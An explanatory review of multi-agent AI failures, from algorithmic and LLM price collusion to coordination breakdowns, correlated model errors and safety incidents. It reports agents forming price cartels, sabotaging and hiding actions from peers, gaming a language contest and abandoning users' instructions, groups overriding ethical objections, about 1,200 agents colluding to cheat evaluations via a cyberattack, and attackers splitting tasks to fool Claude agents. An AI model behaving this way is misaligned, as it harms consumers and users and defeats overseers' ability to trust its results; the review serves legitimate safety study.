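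The type of regret a learner keeps low also matters. Suppose a seller charged 8 on some days and 6 on others. Ordinary regret compares its earnings with what a single price, say 7, would have earned over the whole period. Swap regret also compares them with what the seller would have earned by charging 7 on the days when it charged 8 and keeping its other prices the same. Bichler and colleagues explain that two learners with no swap regret must end up with almost no profit in this market, but two learners with no ordinary regret can still sustain high prices. A competition authority therefore can't rely on a promise of "no regret" that doesn't specify the type.

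### Petrol stations and language models

Some evidence from real markets supports the worry. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may also differ from the rest in other ways, they used decisions at each brand's headquarters to separate the software's effect from those differences.

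Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. In an earlier working paper from the same project, Assad estimated a rise of 9% at stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted it. If the software merely helped stations judge what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it can't show what the programs had learned or whether they punished price cuts.

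Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, which removes one practical obstacle to collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into a market like Calvano's for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level. One version of the instructions added that lower prices usually sell more, and another repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The second led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. In a later version of the paper, the result also held for GPT-5.2.

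The agents kept written plans between periods, so the experimenters could test whether the reasons in them affected prices. They rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, a small effect that shows the written worry influenced the price.

How far prices rise depends heavily on which agents are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

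| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

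The pair with different model sizes kept prices high because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Variety among agents therefore does not reliably prevent high prices. The drop at five sellers fits the usual view that markets with more sellers are harder to rig, but the jump at three does not.

Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects a model to the market can matter as much as the model. Agents that saw the raw history of both firms' prices and named one price every period kept prices high when they competed against agents of the same kind, even with identical products. Agents that instead saw a summary of their own results and chose probabilities over prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who read only the firms' prompts would miss this difference. In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price, the other learned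 to sell just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win back customers. Both agents could keep their prices above cost without ever settling on a fixed price.

Communication makes high prices much easier to arrange. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, reports the same behaviour in a simulated auction, where models from every major developer used an optional chat to form cartels. The prompts hadn't suggested collusion,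 although they described the agents' only function as making profit.

Anthropic then removed the private channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weaker evidence than an agreed price floor. Sellers with equal costs would also match under perfect competition, at a price close to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report the price level for these runs. The runs with the private channel leave no such doubt. In those runs, the number of sellers didn't protect buyers as it did in Keppo's markets, where sellers couldn't talk, because the agents could ask one another what they would accept instead of guessing.

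### Is it collusion?

Some of the disagreement is about what "collusion" means. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as high prices that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed that result. Calvano and colleagues follow a stricter tradition in economics, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason not to undercut one another. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its meaning in competition law. That law has typically targeted explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note, and programs that never exchange messages make no such agreements.

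Researchers also disagree about whether Q-learners punish at all. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt Calvano's market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs, and found the same high prices and the same fall and recovery after a forced price cut. They then stopped the learning and forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other program cut its price, just as it would have after an undercut. A firm that wanted to protect high prices would have little reason to punish a rival for raising them.

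Both sides have noticed that the programs return to their usual prices from almost anywhere. In 92% of Calvano's sessions, the programs returned from all 225 possible pairs of prices, which Calvano and colleagues took as a sign that they could reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in 89% of their pairs but drew a different conclusion. Prices could return the way a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, whichever way it is pushed, so their return doesn't show that the programs were retaliating against the change. Even programs with random tables, which had learned nothing, returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

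The strict definition also requires that undercutting doesn't pay. A single price cut didn't pay in 92% of the pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best long-run plan against each partner's fixed policy, and it would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that they trained until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano had done, the gain was still 10.4%. The programs had stopped experimenting before they found such plans. On this account, prices stay high mainly because the programs don't try the right kind of undercutting, and the threat of retaliation has little effect.

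Calvano and colleagues still have a good argument from their results for programs that cannot use punishment. When they gave the programs no memory of past prices, profits fell almost to the competitive level. When they cut the discount factor to 0.35, the programs kept only 16% of the extra profit instead of 85%. If high prices were merely a failure to find better plans, it isn't obvious why they should depend so much on memory and patience. The audit doesn't answer this, because it kept the discount factor at 0.95 throughout. It does show that prices falling and recovering after a price cut is not enough to prove punishment, so a court that saw such a graph should ask what happens after a price rise.

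High prices can arise without retaliation. The UCB learners in Bichler's experiment responded only to their own profits, so they had no rule for punishing a rival's price cut. The evidence that fear of price wars contributes to high prices is somewhat stronger for language models, because Fish and colleagues altered the agents' plans directly and saw prices change. The agents in Anthropic's private channel made the kind of agreement that competition law commonly covers.

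Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained against each other and stopped them from learning further, and the gap between their prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%. That suggests breaking up pairs, for instance by making firms retrain their programs separately. But the effect may not last. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained against each other and let them keep learning, the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in tens of thousands of periods, or a few weeks at one price a minute. Limits on what sellers can see of one another's data look more durable. Keppo and colleagues connect their result on unequal data with the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing.

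### Five ways to spoil another agent's objective

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) examines cases where an agent damages its own results because of what other agents do. An agent usually pursues a measure that stands in for its real goal, such as clicks for customer satisfaction, and other agents can break the link between the two. Manheim distinguishes five ways this happens.

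| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together push a system to a point where their measures no longer track their goals | Fishing fleets in separate regions each catch the fish they can see, and the whole population collapses |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in one another's way | Research groups spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done |
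| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the situations that another's model handles badly | A trader makes real trades to start a price movement, and other traders' programs follow it |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence | A trader posts orders it intends to cancel, or a shop buys fake reviews |
| Goal co-option | One agent takes control of the computer, data or scoring rule that another relies on | An attacker changes some of the labels from which an image classifier learns |

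Accidental steering can happen without any agent intending harm. In one of Manheim's models, the agents' shared goal is worth a + X when their combined effort X is at or below a threshold, and a − X when it is above. Suppose three fleets share a fishery with a = 20 and a threshold of 10. If each catches 3 tonnes, the total is 9 and the fishery is worth 29. If each catches 4, the total is 12 and the fishery is worth 8. Each fleet can see from its own records that its catch rose from 3 to 4 tonnes, which looks like an improvement, but it cannot see the other fleets' catches.

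Coordination failure can waste resources even when everybody wants the same thing. Suppose two laboratories each have 10 units of money and bid for time on one telescope, which they receive in proportion to their bids. If both bid 1, each gets half the time and has 9 left for research. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left.

In the other three kinds of failure, one agent takes advantage of another. Manheim expects simple agents to suffer most, because an opponent can model them more accurately than they can model the opponent. He also argues that such failures are unavoidable, since no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains other agents like itself. The premise is right, but it implies only that some failures will occur and gives little indication of how frequent or severe they will be. In 2018 Manheim described the failures seen by then as minimally disruptive.

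### The $23 million book about flies

One of Manheim's examples of accidental steering involves two very simple programs. In April 2011 a member of a Berkeley biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than a million dollars each. Eisen, the laboratory's head, describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he followed the listings and worked out the sellers' pricing rules.

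A seller called profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If the lower price on the first day is $1,730,045.91, these rules give the following sequence, to the nearest dollar.

| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,730,046 | 2,198,177 |
| profnath undercuts | 2,194,440 | 2,198,177 |
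| bordeebook adds its markup | 2,194,440 | 2,788,232 |
| profnath undercuts | 2,783,492 | 2,788,232 |
| bordeebook adds its markup | 2,783,492 | 3,536,674 |

Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 at that last stage, within two dollars of the calculated price. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, and they double about every three days. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the same rules would have driven the prices towards zero.

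Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have one. It had far more customer ratings, so it could attract a buyer at a higher price, then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference. Both plans relied on the other seller's price being related to the book's value.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed the price, but bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath had gone back to its old rule, the book would have passed $23 million again in about 51 days.

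Neither program learned. Each multiplied one number by another once a day. Stopping the agents from learning would remove non-stationarity, but it would not have prevented the loop, whereas setting a maximum price in either program would have.

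## Failures in groups of language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can fail in ways that nobody would predict from how well each agent works alone. This happens even though a language-model agent selling a textbook would probably notice that $23 million was the wrong price. It could compare the book with similar ones or ask the rival seller about it.

To fix a failure, a developer needs to know whether it arises only in the group or was already present in each agent. Retraining a model can remove a bad habit, but a poor division of work will cause problems even for good agents. Experimenters can give the whole job to one agent to test whether the model can do it. They can also replace all but one of the agents with scripts to see how the remaining agent treats others.

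### Sharing the work

Programming is a convenient test of coordination because a computer can check the result. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, and the researchers had checked beforehand that the two features could work together. Each agent saw only its own feature's description and worked in a separate copy of the code, but could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged their changes, and the pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features.

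Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent building both features. Since one agent could often do all the work, the loss came from dividing it. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced the number of edits that clashed but didn't significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the edits clashed in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines more easily than on what those lines should do. If one agent's function returns a time in seconds and the other's code treats it as milliseconds, the two edits merge cleanly but the program fails.

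Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check. The other 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that they were about to create a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part.

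Khatua and colleagues suggest that developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify. This is sensible with strangers but unhelpful when a partner works in a separate copy of the code, where the agent can't check its work. Human programmers usually look at each other's changes before merging them, and these agents couldn't, so the setup may have caused part of the failure. The models date from 2025, so their exact success rates are weak evidence about current models.

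Some agents fail to cooperate even when they are able to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a task in which agents are told to maximise the group's revenue and lose nothing by sharing information. Groups running OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The experimenters automated one side of the communication to separate inability from unwillingness, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of the less capable ones. The tendency to withhold was already present in each agent, but testing an agent alone could not have revealed it.

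### Avoiding clashes by avoiding one another

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which also contains its pricing experiment, describes a looser task. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. They shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. All the games were bad, and how the groups were organized made little difference.

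With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but merged few because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only groups running Sonnet 5 both merged most of their changes and shared a fair amount of code.

Anthropic measured sharing by the average proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, weighted by how much the agent had written in each. Suppose an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 0.1 of the first and 0.9 of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A developer who counted only merged changes would have concluded that Opus 4.8 had learned to collaborate.

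Keeping to separate files is a reasonable convention as long as the files fit together in the end. The games' poor quality is weak evidence of a group failure, because Anthropic attributes it to the models' poor taste in games, which a single agent would share.

Large groups did well at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, but roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They had only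 12 finds in common, so running both would have been worthwhile.

The agents in that group built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They could do so safely because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search. But when agents build a game or a web service together, one agent's wrong assumption can break code that several others wrote.

### The same choice at the same moment

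In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work together, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of development) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar problems that they could have warned each other about.

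As the earlier tests with copies of one model showed, such likeness helps agents that must match and harms agents that must spread out. If two agents choose independently, and each picks option k with probability pₖ, they choose the same option with probability

Σ pₖ².

When two agents choose independently, the probability that they pick the same option is their chance of success if they must match and their chance of failure if they must choose differently. This probability is 0.1 with ten equally likely options, and at least 0.81 if both agents choose the same favourite 90% of the time.

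Two of the 30 agents drawn at random had at least a (18 × 17)/(30 × 29) ≈ 35% chance of having picked the same branch name. Telling them all to "choose something unusual" might not help, because they could all find the same thing unusual. A better rule is "add your own number to the name". The agents all follow the same rule, but each has a different number, just as collision-avoidance units on aircraft have different addresses.

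The most wasteful example involved a shared job queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that checked the queue as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. At that rate of checking, one program makes 108,000 requests an hour, so anyone who looked would see the behavior in a test of a single agent. But a server with only one user might handle the load, and the test would then show that the agent completed its job. Limiting each agent's request rate would protect the queue, just as it protects an internet link.

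Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories, and many will run other developers' models. This variation should help with branch names, but it helps less when something happens to all the agents at once.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis, which are many copies of one system though not language-model agents, all met the same problem at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waiting for a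 reply added to the congestion.

Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, but a simple example shows why a backlog can form suddenly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send 5. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to be answered. If the cars had sent 19 requests a minute, there would have been almost no delay.

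This failure appears only at the level of the fleet. In a test with one car at one dark junction, the car would cautiously ask for confirmation, get a quick answer and drive on. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this power cut, the company paused its service, told the cars to park and brought them back in waves. It has since begun to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

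According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some of the taxis were also blocking other taxis. The cars then have to be moved in a certain order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

### Mistakes that different models share

Using models from several developers may not prevent this kind of failure, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, 71 models had answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if their errors were random.

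Some overlap in the models' mistakes is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. As expected, models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed, so choosing the best model from each of several developers gives less variety than it seems to.

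*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of 568 events. The errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, then averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.2 reduces the variance to 0.47 times that of a single forecast. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging reduces it only to 0.85 times, and adding more models of the same kind could never bring it below 0.77.

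Voting also works less well when models make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote also did badly because it weighted weak and strong models equally, so the result doesn't show that every panel is worse than its best member.

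In these examples each model makes its mistakes on its own and the group fails to cancel them, but the harm can still be specific to the group. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. That comparison overstates the problem, because all the firms had the same job description, and 20 firms with identical perfect judgement would have turned away the same 75% of applicants. The worrying cases are those in which all the models reject someone for the same bad reason.

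### What one agent knows and the others don't

Agents also have to decide which of each other's reports to believe. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options such as two routes, using only reports from four scouts. Each scout reported on an overlapping part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, so its reports eventually contradicted those of the honest scouts. The agent didn't know that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

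The scouts were scripts, so this failure occurred in the one agent being tested. The next experiment used real groups of four agents. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, and the facts that favoured the better option were scattered among its members.

Suppose four agents are choosing between candidates X and Y. They all know the same three good points about X, and each knows a different good point about Y. Each agent starts out favouring X by three points to one, but if they pool what they know, Y wins by four points to three. Each agent therefore has to mention the fact that only it knows, and the others have to take it seriously even though everyone seems to agree on X.

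Over 400 runs per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts that all the agents shared pointed to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. Human groups have the same weakness.

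Making the agents more trusting or more sceptical can't solve both problems. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will do better when facts are scattered and worse when a scout lies. Anthropic suggests that people manage this tradeoff through institutions. For example, reputation discourages lying, and courts discount testimony from interested parties but still listen to a lone witness. An agent that meets its partners for the first time and won't remember them afterwards has nothing comparable.

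Agents can also give too much weight to status. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a majority could win over a moderator that had initially disagreed with it. When one agent appeared to have authority, agents later in the chain dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of the plan that agent preferred.

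Agreement between agents can provide no extra evidence if they rely on the same source. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers tried to mislead six agents over two weeks. One researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents were rightly suspicious, but they checked by asking the chat account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would have given the same answer. They then congratulated each other on their caution. Either agent could have made this mistake alone, but the other's agreement made the conclusion look better supported than it was.

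### Three languages for one program

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have instructions that cannot all be followed. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program to a different language. At first, none knew about the others. The experimenters watched each group for up to four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

Each agent kept finding its work missing because the other two were following instructions to replace it. All three soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, and some hid what they were doing. Each defensive step looked like an attack to the other two, which then took stronger measures.

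| How a run could end | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way |
| No settlement | The agents were still in conflict when time ran out |

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following different orders rather than being hostile. In many of these runs, they apologised, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in.

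The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. The Mythos models often shut the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

Agents also sometimes reach a truce that their users would not have wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions under rules the agents had made themselves. Asking a human lets the people whose instructions conflict make the decision.

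The instructions caused the conflict, since no behaviour could have satisfied all three. How far it escalated depended on the agents, because different models behaved very differently in the same situation. A developer could test for escalation with a single agent and a script that keeps replacing its work.

Sometimes a system's rules create the conflict. Huang and colleagues had three agents queue for a processor with 20 cheap hours. Each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job, and an agent that finished a job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When promotion was free, the first and third agents in the queue tended to promote each other and finish both their jobs, leaving the second with nothing. An $80 fee made these alliances shorter and less harmful.

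Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, but the alternative wasn't obviously better. If the agents had kept to the original order, their first jobs would have taken 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none could have afforded its second job at the higher price, so all three projects would have been left half-finished. Under the alliance, two projects were finished and one never started. Whether that is worse depends on how much the designer cares about equal access, and the agents had no instructions about that.

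### When the group behaves worse than its members

The agents in the conversion experiment had conflicting instructions, whereas Shen and colleagues studied groups that shared a goal. They asked whether these groups kept to the ethical standards that their members followed when working alone. In ten of the 12 tasks, agents gave business advice in situations based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In the other two, agents wrote software that could do better on a business measure by doing harm, such as a news service that could attract more readers by recommending false stories.

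In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because that would have been predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. A group of agents running the same model proposed marketing loans with automatic refinancing to people in poor areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the group scored higher than the single agent for business value (0.8 vs. 0.1) but lower for ethics (0.35 vs. 1.0).

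Dividing the work was one cause. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting costs, did them without considering the overall purpose. Agents with a broader view raised objections by email, but the others ignored them and then left them out of later messages. In the software tasks, agents that reviewed a colleague's work mostly ran the existing tests and approved it.

A group that leaves out objectors can behave worse than its members even if no member changes its mind. If each agent refuses a harmful request half the time, a group of eight that carries on with whoever is willing will stop only if all eight refuse. That happens once in 256 cases if their decisions are independent. Outright refusals explain only part of the result, since about 78% of the ethics gap remained when Shen and colleagues removed them from the Opus 4.1 comparison. Human raters also judged the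 groups' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

The table shows how far a group's ethics score fell below a single agent's. A newer model closed most of this gap on some tasks.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news | 0.142 | 0.142 |

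On the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended fewer false stories than Opus 4.1 both alone and in groups, so the gap between working alone and working in groups stayed the same. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no gap, but GPT-4.1 already scored low for ethics alone. Similar scores alone and in groups can therefore mean either that a group kept its members' standards or that those standards were already low.

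### Bad rules, warnings and unwanted teamwork

The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study ran for longer and had email, chat accounts and control of their own computers. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a constitution that the researcher could keep editing. Ash followed harmful rules that the researcher added later, and shared the document with another agent without being asked. Sharing it could have exposed the whole group to Ash's weakness.

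In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than the 27 million used in the search for security flaws. One of them also set up a background process to check for new messages, with no condition for stopping it, which is more worrying than the token use.

Contact between agents also prevented harm. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while Mira, which ran the same model, agreed to it. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity. Doug recognised the request and warned Mira that it looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Shapira and colleagues report individual cases, so their study shows that these things can happen but not how often.

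A much larger group, of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, tampered with a test in the summer of 2026, though nobody had authorised them to coordinate. Agents then carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to tests they were taking. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents used a shared message board during it. At the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated across test runs.

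Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, considers how much the group was to blame. Some OpenAI agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and some used methods that others had shared. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to others. But an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have strengthened a tendency its members already had. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals, so the incident is a poor guide to how ordinary deployed agents behave.

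The coding pairs in CooperBench could hardly build two features together, yet these agents kept up a shared effort for days. But the tasks were very different. An agent that finds one useful answer can post it for everyone, as the agents looking for security flaws did, whereas the coding agents' changes had to fit together exactly.

### Does safety carry over from members to groups?

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but can't read the records. Together they can leak the records, though neither could do so alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which produce the forbidden third when combined. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches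 a similar conclusion by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe once they can exchange messages.

These proofs show that checking each agent separately can't guarantee a safe group, but not that most groups are unsafe or that groups can't be checked as a whole. In the example, a designer who listed what the two agents could do together would find the leak at once. Making such a list gets harder when agents can acquire new tools or meet agents from other companies. Attackers have used the same weakness. Anderson describes a hacking campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into tasks that looked harmless to the Claude agents carrying them out.

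A group can also be safer than its members, depending on how it makes decisions. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous action. If any one agent can carry out the action after approving it, the probability that a group of 100 does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If two specific agents must approve it, the probability is 0.01², or one in 10,000. Doug's warning to Mira worked a little like a second approval.

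That calculation depends on the agents failing independently. If they are copies that all fail in the same circumstances, requiring a second approval leaves the risk at 1%. The group of 100 also has only a 1% chance of a failure, but any failure involves all 100 agents. Anderson therefore argues that the model monitoring a group should ideally come from a different family. This is good advice, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that it will help less than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

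*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that companies test how agents behave together, even when each has passed its own safety evaluation, and test across deployments that share models or tools. Few developers appear to do much of this yet. Anderson found only two examples in the safety reports that accompany new models. One was a set of basic tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was a simulation of agents running competing vending businesses.
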